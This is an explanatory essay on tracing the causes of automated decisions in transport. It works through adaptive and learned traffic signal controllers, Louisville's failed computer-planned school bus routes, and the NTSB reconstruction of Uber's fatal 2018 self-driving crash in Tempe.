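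Adaptive systems adjust signal timings to current traffic. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that two long-established ones, SCOOT and SCATS, collect readings from vehicle detectors across a network, adjust the coordinated timings and send new settings to the controller at each junction. People wrote the rules, so an engineer can still follow the calculation, but the length of a green light may now depend on a detector several streets away. Some later methods let each junction set its own timing from the queues nearby, without depending on a central computer.

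In reinforcement learning, a training program finds the rule, called a policy, by trial and error. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) gives a typical example at a simulated junction of four roads. The state, or the information the policy uses, consists of 21 numbers: which of four phases is on, whether it has lasted the minimum five seconds, and the queue length and traffic density on each of eight incoming lanes. The action is the choice of the next phase, made every five seconds. The reward scores each action by the change in the total time vehicles have spent waiting, and it is negative when waiting grows.

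Training looks for the policy that earns the largest sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Gozlan and Goldman set γ at 0.99, so a reward that comes 100 decisions later, a little over eight minutes, counts for about 37 percent of its face value. They used two neural networks. One gives each phase a probability. The other estimates V(s), the sum of rewards still to come from state s. After each decision, the program compares the result with the estimate:

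δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the new state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate was −40, the decision earned −3 and the estimate for the new state is −30. Then δ is −3 − 29.7 + 40, or 7.3. Things went better than expected, so the program adjusts the first network to make that phase slightly more likely in similar states. Gozlan and Goldman repeated this for 100,000 decisions in SUMO, a simulator that moves every car individually. An untrained policy chooses phases more or less at random, which is a good reason not to let it learn on a real street.

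### What cities have installed

Most traffic lights are not run by a learned controller. Of the 578 junctions with signals that Bangkok's city administration runs, 433 still had fixed timing plans in February 2026, while 71 adjusted their timing using detectors in the road and 74 using cameras (The Thaiger, *Bangkok rolls out adaptive CCTV-AI traffic lights to tackle traffic*). *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2021 figure that fewer than 5 percent of North American junctions with signals had adaptive control of any sort. "AI traffic lights" can also mean that a learned model counts the cars in a camera picture while an ordinary rule sets the timing.

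In some cities the software only recommends changes to signal plans. Google's Green Light models traffic patterns from Google Maps driving data and proposes changes that city engineers can implement "in as little as five minutes", according to Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*. Boston's engineers have used it to retime or coordinate 114 junctions. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, delays at newly retimed junctions fell by 13.5 percent on average and unnecessary stops by 20 percent, and 18 cities now use the tool. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that runs to the end of 2027, at no cost to the city (Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*). Miovision's product, announced in May 2026, searches for better plans with a genetic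 algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best plans found so far. The agency chooses the objective, an engineer approves the plan, and the software keeps earlier versions.

Elsewhere the software changes the lights itself. In Beijing's Haidian district, a system at 19 junctions generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can lengthen a green light by 1 to 15 seconds, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). In the city's Chaoyang district, AI agents at 62 junctions diagnose congestion, write new timings and issue them, with an automatic check of the network every 15 to 20 minutes (Beijing Daily, *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半*, 2026). In north-east England, a system covering 196 sets of signals in the Tees Valley forecasts congestion and changes phases without an operator, Inc. Russia reports.

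Reinforcement learning in the strict sense has also been used on real streets, on a small scale. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, the British company VivaCity says it has run a policy at a Manchester junction from 7am to 7pm, alternating it with the existing system for comparison. It later used the technology in Cambridge, where journey times for motor traffic were similar to those under a well-tuned conventional system, although the company's chief executive told Connecting Cambridgeshire that the AI was better at detecting pedestrians and cyclists. The large gains reported in research papers come almost entirely from simulations, often from comparisons with weaker systems.

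The announcements from Boston, Bangkok and Beijing report average delays, stops and speeds, but none explains what caused any individual change of the lights.

### One decision worked by hand

A rule called max-pressure is simple enough to trace on paper. Engineers devised it to send data through radio networks, and researchers adapted it to road junctions around 2012. For each phase, the controller subtracts the queue beyond the junction from the queue waiting to enter it. The difference is the pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light.

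| Road | Cars waiting | Cars beyond the junction | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| East–west | 8 | 1 | 7 |

East–west gets green although its queue is shorter, because most of the cars released northwards would join the back of another queue. The but-for test takes one line of arithmetic. North–south would have got green if there had been fewer than five cars beyond the junction, or fewer than four waiting on the east–west road.

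The full rule also uses two numbers that people choose or estimate. The first is the rate at which cars can cross on green, which multiplies each pressure. If the north–south road had three lanes and east–west only one, the pressures would be 9 and 7, and north–south would get the green light. The second is the share of drivers expected to join each queue beyond the junction, which weights that queue. Suppose the nine cars beyond the junction stood in two lanes, five to go straight on and four to turn, and half the drivers took each lane. The rule would then subtract 4.5 instead of 9, and north–south would get the green light with a pressure of 7.5. An engineer who enters an out-of-date turning share can therefore change which road gets the green light, even if every detector works.

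The nine cars are waiting at the next junction to the north, where the controller had just chosen between them and a cross street. They had four cars beyond them, a pressure of 5. The cross street had 14 waiting and six beyond, a pressure of 8, so the controller gave it the green. If the nine had got the green instead and six of them had crossed, three would have been left, and the first junction's north–south pressure would have been 12 − 3 = 9, enough to beat 7. The northern junction's decision was therefore a but-for cause of the decision to the south. The 14 cars on the cross street may in turn have come from a third junction's decision, or from a school that had just closed for the day.

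Each controller works only from the queues on its own approaches and exits, so its log may record a queue of nine without showing what caused it. To trace the cause, an investigator also needs the neighbouring junctions' logs, with clocks that agree to within a few seconds.

Max-pressure is also mathematically guaranteed to stop queues from growing without limit if any way of running the signals can. The proof assumes that streets have unlimited room for queues, that each turning movement has its own queue and that the share of drivers making each turn never changes. Real streets fill up and block the junction behind them, so later versions of the rule divide each queue by the space available. *PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) reports a simulation in which max-pressure cut the average journey from 650 seconds under a fixed plan to 475. Al Asif and colleagues report that, in the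 field, a version based on travel times cut travel times by only 4 percent compared with an optimised fixed plan.

### The same junction under a neural network

A neural network can choose the phase instead. It takes in the same four counts along with other readings, multiplies and adds them through several layers, and outputs, for example, 0.83 for east–west and 0.17 for north–south. Its decision may well be better than the rule's, but the threshold is the first thing lost, because nothing in the network corresponds to "fewer than five cars beyond".

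An investigator with the network and the stored readings can find a threshold for this one moment by rerunning the decision with eight cars beyond the junction, then seven, and so on until the decision changes. The threshold might be six cars in this traffic and two in other traffic. The decision might even change back at a lower number, which can't happen with the subtraction rule. The guarantee about queues also no longer applies, because it was proved only for that rule.

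A controller's decision may have no causal link to traffic at the northern junction. Gozlan and Goldman's policy has no inputs for traffic beyond its own junction, so the nine cars could have influenced a particular choice only by backing up into that junction's lanes. If the policy sends more cars into the jam, the explanation is the designers' choice of detectors and inputs.

These networks are small. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, measured one that stores 5,476 bytes, or about 1,400 numbers, and needs about 184,000 arithmetic operations per decision. Nobody can read even a network this small, so the researchers tried to replace such networks with short formulas that make the same choices. A language model proposes formulas for scoring each phase, and checks reject those that break basic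 principles, for example by giving a phase a lower score when more cars are waiting for it. The program then adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each phase at each junction, chosen to best match the network's past decisions. Finally, it ranks the formulas by how often they agree with the network and how well traffic flows under them.

At one junction in Hangzhou, the formula agreed with the network on 93 percent of decisions, while max-pressure agreed on 81 percent. Average travel time was 84 seconds with the formula, 86 with the network and 104 with max-pressure. The formula rewards pressure, gives extra weight to the busiest direction and adds a little for leaving the lights as they are. It also gives two of the four phases a bonus of 0.42 and another a penalty of 0.34. Drivers who depend on the penalised phase can see the exact penalty, but the only reason for it is that these values best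 imitated a network that nobody could read.

Across seven road networks with five traffic patterns each, average agreement ranged from 48 to 84 percent depending on the type of neural controller. The controller with 84 percent agreement only chooses between keeping the current phase and moving to the next, which makes high agreement easier to reach, and its formulas made journeys 18 percent longer on average. Xie and colleagues also measured agreement on the same decisions they had used to fit the bonuses, which probably inflates the figures. A formula that differs from the network on a third of decisions may control traffic well, but it can't reliably explain why the network turned a particular light red.

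It may be simpler to install the formula and do without the network. Liao and colleagues searched directly for formulas that minimise average travel time. For one Hangzhou junction their program found

priority = L × D²,

where L is the number of cars on the incoming lane relative to the capacity of the roads, and D is the share of the junction's vehicles that are on that lane and close enough to cross during one green. In simulation, travel time averaged 90 seconds with their method, against 121 with max-pressure and about 120 with a leading neural controller. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, at least in a simulator.

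A reader can also see at once what the formula leaves out. In the worked example, if the roads have equal capacity and all waiting cars are close to the junction, the priorities are in the ratio 12³ to 8³, or about 3.4 to 1, so north–south gets the green light. The nine cars beyond the junction do not affect this result. An engineer who dislikes that can object before anyone installs the formula. She would learn less by asking why D is squared, because the answer is that squaring it gave shorter journeys in the simulator.

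### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

The natural way to look for the causes of a neural controller's decision is to restore the recorded situation, change one thing and run the controller again. The investigator's needs depend on the level of cause being tested.

| Level | One thing to change | What it takes to find out the new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Four cars beyond the junction instead of nine | The stored readings and the exact model version |
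| Model | Last month's version instead of this month's | Both versions and the stored readings |
| Design | A reward that also counts pedestrians' waiting | New training runs in a simulator |
| Authority | An engineer who rejects the timing plan | Approval records and the engineer's own account |

For the first two rows, an investigator can work out which phase the controller would have chosen without using a simulator, but working out what would have happened to the traffic requires a simulator for every row.

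Gozlan and Goldman built a tool that does this while the controller is running. At each decision, it samples 100 actions from the policy's probabilities, simulates each distinct action, and repeats the process from each new state until it has simulated three decisions (about 15 seconds) ahead. It then compares the policy's most likely path with the most likely alternative on measures such as queues and rewards. The operator gets a short summary labelled "trust", "watch" or "intervene".

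To test the tool, Gozlan and Goldman parked a vehicle on the northbound lane for ten minutes, too far back for the sensors to detect it or the queue behind it. Two decisions after the blockage began, the policy strongly favoured the current phase, but the tool gave the label "intervene" and recommended a different phase. Fifty decisions later, it gave the label "trust". They also ran feature attribution for comparison, but it could only divide the policy's output among sensor readings that looked normal.

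The demonstration covers one invented accident and describes two decisions in detail, and user studies are still to come. Ten seconds is very little time for a queue to form, so the first warning may have had nothing to do with the blockage. Running the same moment without the stationary vehicle would show whether it did. The replay could reflect the blockage only because the simulator already contained that vehicle. On a real street, a city would have to reconstruct the traffic from its sensors, which would have missed the vehicle.

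Sampling actions from the policy's own probabilities can miss the alternative an investigator cares about. If the policy gives a phase a probability of 0.5 percent, there is about a 61 percent chance that 100 samples will not include it. After an incident, it would be better to force each possible phase in turn.

Other researchers look for the smallest change to the state that would have made a learned controller act differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), they have so far applied these methods only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Some research controllers use a language model that gives a written reason for each signal phase, though that reason may not be what produced the choice.

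### When the simulator differs from the street

A replay shows what would have happened in the simulator. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a controller's results can change when it leaves the simulator it learned in. They trained policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and moved them to another, SUMO, which stood in for the street. The road networks came from five places in the United States, Germany and China. Both simulators had the same roads, traffic and signal settings, and the researchers tuned them to agree. Average travel times still differed by 0.3 to 19.3 seconds. At one junction in Cologne, the average travel time under the same policy was 42.1 seconds in CityFlow and 55.4 in SUMO.

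Al Rafi and colleagues then introduced four kinds of difference one at a time, in what the sensors report, how the lights carry out a command, how people drive and what the agency wants. Each made the controllers perform worse. The most damaging was a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between choosing a phase and getting it, which in some cases added hundreds of seconds or more to average travel times. Methods that forecast the traffic at the end of the delay recovered most of the loss. No remedy for poor sensing or different driving worked everywhere, and when sensors failed, even the best one often made performance worse. Sensor failure is not rare. In a study they cite, a quarter of 2,263 motorway detectors sent no data for seven months. Each of their results comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. A second simulator is also probably more like the first than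 any real street is.

Some of these errors may cancel out in a replay, because an investigator compares two runs of the same simulator. If both runs make journeys ten seconds too short, the difference between them may still be right. Errors that affect one run more than the other distort the comparison. In the study's settings for snow, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2.6, so a driver starting from rest takes 6.3 seconds to cover ten metres instead of 2.8. A replay of a snowy day with dry-road settings would let too many cars through on an extra green light and overstate its benefit.

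A simulator cannot answer questions about behaviour it does not model. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a simulation of a junction in Kuwait using hourly traffic counts from the Interior Ministry's sensors. Several of its driving parameters are the simulator's defaults, and its drivers never run a red light. The simulation could help estimate whether a different phase would have shortened a queue, but it could not show whether a long red light led an impatient driver to cause a crash.

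An investigator can check a replay by first running it unchanged. If the simulated queues don't match those in the log, the altered run deserves little trust. If they do, the investigator can repeat the altered run with several plausible settings for driver behavior to see whether the result depends on them. Testing a change to the controller's design takes even more runs, because two training runs with the same settings can produce different policies.

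### Choosing what the lights are for

Suppose one of the 12 vehicles waiting on the north–south road is a bus with 40 people on board. Max-pressure counts it as one vehicle and gives east–west the green light. If the controller counted people instead, and each car held one person, 51 would be waiting and 9 would be beyond the junction, so north–south would get the green light by 42 to 7. The sensors and arithmetic are equally good in both versions, but the versions differ in whose time counts, which somebody decided in advance.

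A single car on a side street, with nobody beyond the junction, has a pressure of 1, so it has to wait for as long as the main road's pressure is 2 or more. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version that instead uses how long the first vehicle in each queue has been travelling through the network. Choosing between the two versions means deciding how long a few people may have to wait so that many can move.

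Developers often choose the controller's training reward for convenience. Liao and colleagues point out that training typically rewards short queues or low pressure at a junction, while public agencies judge signals by total throughput, average travel time or emissions. Al Rafi and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by scoring controllers on objectives that gave more weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness between the roads entering a junction. On every road network, controllers trained with the usual reward did worse than one trained on the agency's objective. Their study, like much of this research, leaves out pedestrians.

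*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) includes traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York among the examples in its general argument about human oversight. Santoro, a professor of management, argues that governments reassure the public by keeping a person "in the loop", but that this person usually only reviews outputs at the end, after choices of objective, data and constraints have shaped them. Many bad outcomes occur when a system works as designed, so the reviewer finds no error to correct. In his hypothetical city, a platform gradually moves investment towards neighbourhoods that already do well, though no single decision is clearly wrong. Santoro calls the expectation that such a reviewer can provide accountability the "oversight fallacy". He wants elected officials to authorise the trade-offs beforehand and to build limits on the objective into the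 system.

A controller that acts by itself and chooses a junction's signal phase every five seconds makes 17,280 choices a day. Nobody could review them all, and even someone who could would see only that the controller had reduced waiting, as intended.

Pang, Sabir and Ashraf (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Understanding and Managing Transportation Behavior in Sustainable Smart Cities*, take the opposite view, that AI in transport should support decisions and leave final authority to people. Their cases include coaches that stop where they shouldn't and taxis driven by unregistered drivers. Human review is meaningful in such cases because an inspector can check them against evidence and regulations. It is also meaningful, to a lesser degree, for Green Light and Miovision's software. A timing plan is a short table that stays in force for weeks or months, and an engineer who knows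 the junction can see that it leaves too little time for people to cross. She can reject the plan or ask for one with a different objective. Santoro's criticism applies to her only if she approves plans without the time, information or authority to do this.

Reviewing results can also catch problems that authorisation beforehand cannot. Amsterdam chose and justified its fairness measure for Smart Check in advance, but an alderman stopped the system after seeing its pilot results. Many failures also have causes other than the objective. For example, someone watching the outputs can catch a dead detector that reports an empty road. VivaCity's developers built alerts for system and performance problems before leaving their Manchester junction unmonitored.

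The objective does not determine what a learned controller will do, either. In the trials by Liao and colleagues, one type of neural controller had an average travel time of 119.6 seconds at a Hangzhou junction, with a standard deviation of 43 seconds across repetitions, although every repetition used the same reward. A council that had approved that reward would still not have known which of the resulting controllers its residents would get.

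## Louisville's computer-planned school bus routes

A school bus plan should be easier to check than a traffic light controller, because it is a list of stops and times that people can read before any bus leaves. On 9 August 2023, Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, Kentucky, began the school year with a new bus plan from the company AlphaRoute. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the last child got home just before 10 pm and that many parents called the police about missing children. *A District's Bus 'Disaster' Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage* (Blad, 2023) reports that the district then cancelled six days of classes.

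### Fewer buses and more start times

The district had been losing drivers for years. AlphaRoute's first contract, in June 2021, was meant to cut routes from roughly 950 to 650, according to the television station WHAS11. By the end of the 2022–23 school year there were 731, and buses were still often dropping children off after 6:30 pm. AlphaRoute's plan for the next year used 567 buses. Its contracts totaled $858,167. Many of these figures come from *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit by Prismatic Services that the district commissioned after the failure.

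The new routes started on the same day as a school choice plan and new school start times. The choice plan let families in west Louisville pick a school near home or one farther away, while students already enrolled could stay where they were. Staff thought this plan alone would require 100 more routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125. Most schools now opened at 7:40, 8:40 or 9:40, with six more start times for the rest, so most drivers had to make at least three runs each morning instead of the two they were used to. The district wanted 650 drivers, but since November 2022 its staff had expected to have about 550.

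### How a routing optimiser saves buses

A routing optimiser works from students' addresses, a map with driving times and the schools' opening times. It assigns students to stops, joins the stops into runs, and gives each bus as many runs as it can fit in. If a bus can finish one run and reach the start of another in time, the two runs are linked and need only one bus between them. So

buses needed = runs − links.

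Staggered start times reduce the number of drivers needed. Three runs to schools that all open at 7:40 have no links and need three buses. If the schools open an hour apart, and each run takes less than an hour including the drive to the next one, there are two links and one bus can do all three runs.

Using fewer buses can lengthen journeys. *School bus routing by maximizing trip compatibility* (2017) tested a model designed to create links between trips. The model needed up to 13.5 percent fewer buses than traditional models but added 5.8 minutes of travel per bus. The model in *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) minimises students' total travel time, and cut it by 22 to 25 percent in real districts. Louisville asked for greater efficiency, less crowded buses, shorter rides and later starts for older students. AlphaRoute began its note in reply with "reduce bus count" and did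 not mention crowding or ride times.

An optimiser also depends on what people tell it about how long things take:

run time = driving time + a × stops + b × students.

AlphaRoute asked the district for these values in a spreadsheet. The district answered "60?" for a, the seconds at each stop, and "10?" for b, the seconds for each student. AlphaRoute then noted 30 for a and 5 for b. The district had also written "15-20?" for how many minutes before the bell buses should reach school, and AlphaRoute noted 5.

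AlphaRoute expected an average run to carry 46.7 students, with 6.5 at each stop, according to WDRB, another local station. Such a run would have about seven stops, which would take nearly 15 minutes using the district's guesses and half as long using AlphaRoute's values. If the district's guesses were right but the plan used AlphaRoute's values, a bus with no spare time between runs would reach its first school about 2 minutes after the bell, its second 10 minutes after and its third 17 minutes after.

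GPS records from 9 August show a similar pattern. Of the arrivals they captured, 45 percent were late at schools opening at 7:40, 74 percent at 8:40 and 82 percent at 9:40. Any early delay carries over to later runs, so stop times may not be the main reason. Many drivers were also in unfamiliar areas, with more than 30 pages of directions instead of the usual 12 or so. Some of the plan's assumptions were cautious. It allowed for all of the more than 60,000 students entitled to a seat, but drivers counted only about 51,000 riders that December.

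### What the auditors found

The district hired Prismatic Services, a consultancy in North Carolina, in October 2023. The auditors conducted 101 interviews, 89 of them with district staff, and visited 32 schools. They also collected 220 items in their first request for records and received 109 replies to a survey of principals. They found that few staff had kept notes on meetings or the reasons for decisions. Some interviewees feared retaliation.

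The auditors' report, released in March 2024, lists five conditions that led to the failure: project management, the introduction of new systems, communication, how leaders made decisions, and the contractor's performance. The auditors do not say how much each one contributed. Four of the five concern the district's management. Even the conclusions about the contractor deal mainly with how the district hired AlphaRoute, without competing bids or reference checks. Cincinnati's school district had paid AlphaRoute $150,000 under a contract that began in 2022, and told WHAS11 that it "was not satisfied with the results" and had to redo the routes. The auditors treat the driver shortage as something leaders knew about and failed to plan for, and they treat data problems as part of the poor routing.

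| Level | What the audit found | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The district did not regularly count riders, and some daycare centres appear to have been entered as homes | How far faulty data explains the students left out of the plan |
| Model | Some runs were too long, some stops were unsafe, and some buses served several schools with the same start time | Why the optimiser chose those routes |
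| Design | AlphaRoute put the number of buses first and assumed short stops | Who in the district, if anyone, approved the changed values |
| Authority | Leaders kept the transportation department out of the planning and did not give the school board their driver forecasts | Who decided to open on 9 August despite the warnings |

The audit identifies many factors that probably contributed to the late buses. However, it describes no attempt to rerun the optimiser with longer stop times or more drivers, so it cannot be used to determine which changes would have got the buses there on time.

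### Late routes and 5,000 extra stops

AlphaRoute and the auditors disagree about who was late. According to the audit, the final routes arrived on about 17 July, although the district had expected to review routes in the spring. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company had delivered a complete plan in May, but the district then asked for another based on new student data, which it sent only in mid-June. An email of 13 June with the subject "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario" supports his account of when the data was sent, and also suggests that the district did not regard the May plan as final. The agreement covering this work set no delivery dates, so it doesn't establish who was late.

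They also disagree about the stops. AlphaRoute said that district staff had raised the number of stops in its finished plan from 33,363 to 38,389 without always allowing more time for them. The auditors replied that staff had to add at least some of these because the plan had left students out. They estimated that about 1,500 students who were staying at their old schools needed 3,000 stops, that students with a stop in only one direction needed 1,250, and that other errors accounted for 768. These estimates total 5,018, almost exactly the 5,026 stops added.

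That match is probably misleading, because the largest estimate gives each of the 1,500 students separate morning and afternoon stops, although AlphaRoute expected several students to share a stop. Hanlon says that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop, and calls the finding that the plan overlooked nearly all of two schools "100% untrue". Neither the company nor the district could tell the auditors how many stops staff had added for each reason. With a log of the reason for each change, the auditors could have resolved most of these questions.

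Both sides could be partly right. If the plan left a child out, someone had to add a stop, and the bus ran late if nobody then adjusted the timetable. The coordinators who made these changes had received one training session on AlphaRoute's software in July, and some estimated the extra minutes with Google Maps.

AlphaRoute also accuses the auditors of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic Services advises school districts on bus routes and start times. Prismatic says it sells neither algorithms nor routing software and disclosed its other work when it bid. The objection has some merit, since the audit repeatedly compares Louisville with a Maryland district that is a Prismatic client, and several board members wanted to hire Prismatic to help with the next year's routes. It matters less for findings based on GPS records or the district's documents.

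### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) describes the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one official responsible when many have contributed to a decision in different ways. Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computing in 1996, since many people and companies usually help build a program. Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He would judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and acted voluntarily, which lets people offer excuses such as ignorance or compulsion.

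Much of the Louisville case fits this description. The employee who wrote "60?" could say the question mark invited a correction. AlphaRoute could say it used the student data the district sent. A coordinator who added a stop for a forgotten child was doing her job. Several board members said they had relied on assurances from staff. None of these acts seems serious enough to explain why children got home at 10 pm. The degree of responsibility described earlier would not help much, because calculating it requires knowing which combinations of changes would have prevented the delays.

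District leaders decided to open schools on 9 August despite warnings about the bus routes. Several days beforehand, they had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. In the auditors' survey, 77 percent of responding principals said they had major concerns when they first saw their routes. One school's leaders pointed out that buses would arrive more than an hour after classes ended, and central office essentially told them to wait and see what happened on the first day. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that Superintendent Marty Pollio later admitted that drivers had said the routes were "too far and too hard" and that the district should have listened to them.

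Ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for anyone who saw these warnings and could have postponed the opening or asked the board to do so. They may not have foreseen delays of several hours, but they expected widespread lateness and still put only the usual number of staff on the parents' phone line. The audit refers to "JCPS leaders" without identifying who read the report or decided to go ahead. Many people helped produce the bad plan, but far fewer could have stopped its use, and better records would probably have identified those few.

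### Whether the software's opacity mattered

Schreiner (2023) reports that AlphaRoute had promoted its "machine-learning technology" to the district but, after the failure, denied having used AI there at all. Whether it used AI makes little difference to tracing the delays, because people could see that the plan was bad without the code. Coordinators found problems within days of getting the routes, and two reporters, Clark and Hicks (2023), tested a randomly chosen schedule by trying to drive it.

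The opacity that mattered came earlier, while the plan could still be changed. In January 2023 AlphaRoute sent the district a draft that needed about 570 buses, with "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". The draft included proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but omitted how many students would have longer walks or rides and how long each driver's day would be. The district could have asked for those figures and made approval depend on them. The transportation department might have known to ask, but its director had asked to join the planning team and been refused.

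Some design choices remain unexplained, such as the reduced use of depots, where students change buses. Before 2023, probably at least half of the runs used depots, and AlphaRoute's plan cut this to less than a fifth. The auditors found no record of why. Access to the optimiser might have helped explain the change, because someone could have required more use of depots and seen how many buses the plan then needed. AlphaRoute guards its software closely. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that the company complained that the audit had exposed trade secrets by printing screenshots.

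The district's records were also an obstacle. The auditors found fewer emails than they expected and could not tell whether staff had deleted the missing ones or never written them. One leader reported feeling encouraged to send text messages instead, because people thought public records law was less likely to cover texts.

### What happened afterwards

By December 2023, 66 percent of the principals surveyed said transportation was "much worse" than the year before. The buses drove 45 percent more miles that month than in December 2022, even though there were far fewer buses. In April 2024, against the lead auditor's advice, the school board cut transportation to magnet schools, which draw students from across the district.

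Rob Fulk became chief operations officer in October 2023. Pollio was still superintendent in May 2024, when he and his staff responded to the audit. They accepted all but one of its recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). The one they didn't accept was to name a person to manage each outside contract, which they said the district already did. The auditors had found that contracts rarely named anyone. Brian Yearwood was superintendent by August 2026, according to Condra's *What JCPS families need to know before the 1st day of school*.

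AlphaRoute received the full amount of its contracts. Its last invoice was dated 20 July 2023, almost three weeks before school opened, so the district could not withhold payment when the routes failed.

By May 2024 the district had hired all but one member of its own new routing team, Louisville Public Media reported. One driver later told WDRB that the year had been "a dream" compared with the one before, because drivers had more or less designed their own routes. Mistakes still happen. In August 2026 the district moved a sixth-grader's stop to an unsafe road and blamed a mapping error, according to Schanie in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*. It moved the stop back less than 24 hours after WDRB first reported the family's concerns.

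## Driverless cars in Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had far better records to work with than the auditors in Louisville. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report, reconstructs the crash and follows the software's decisions in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

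### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with cameras, radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict the object's path, and planned the car's movement around that prediction.

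| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Speed 44 mph; Vasquez has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
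| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It then could not detect that Herzberg was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, but Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to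 look out for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around Herzberg. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, the software held off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard again or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards it could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

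Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about five of the last six seconds before the impact, and for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. According to streaming records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### What would have prevented the collision

The NTSB and the two companies tested several counterfactuals. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on an attentive driver would have had a clear view of Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

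The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But the British organisation Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle.

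Uber ran a simulation using its software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. That software included several changes, such as keeping an object's earlier positions when the object was reclassified, so the simulation cannot show which of them mattered.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much difference the one-second pause made. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at the software's maximum of 7 m/s², its speed on reaching that point would have been

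√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s,

or about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in place, the car would have needed more than a second to reach full braking and would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. The rule against braking merely to soften a collision would have ruled out even that. Removing the pause alone would therefore have made little difference. This is the kind of case in which the but-for test misses a cause, because three settings each stood in the way of hard braking. Uber later dropped the pause and the rule, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s² per second.

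The city's street design may also have contributed to the crash. The central reservation had an X-shaped pattern of bricks that looked like a footpath, although signs directed people to the crosswalk. Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Investigators could not determine how Herzberg reached the central reservation, so nobody can say whether the pattern influenced where she crossed.

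### Causes inside the company

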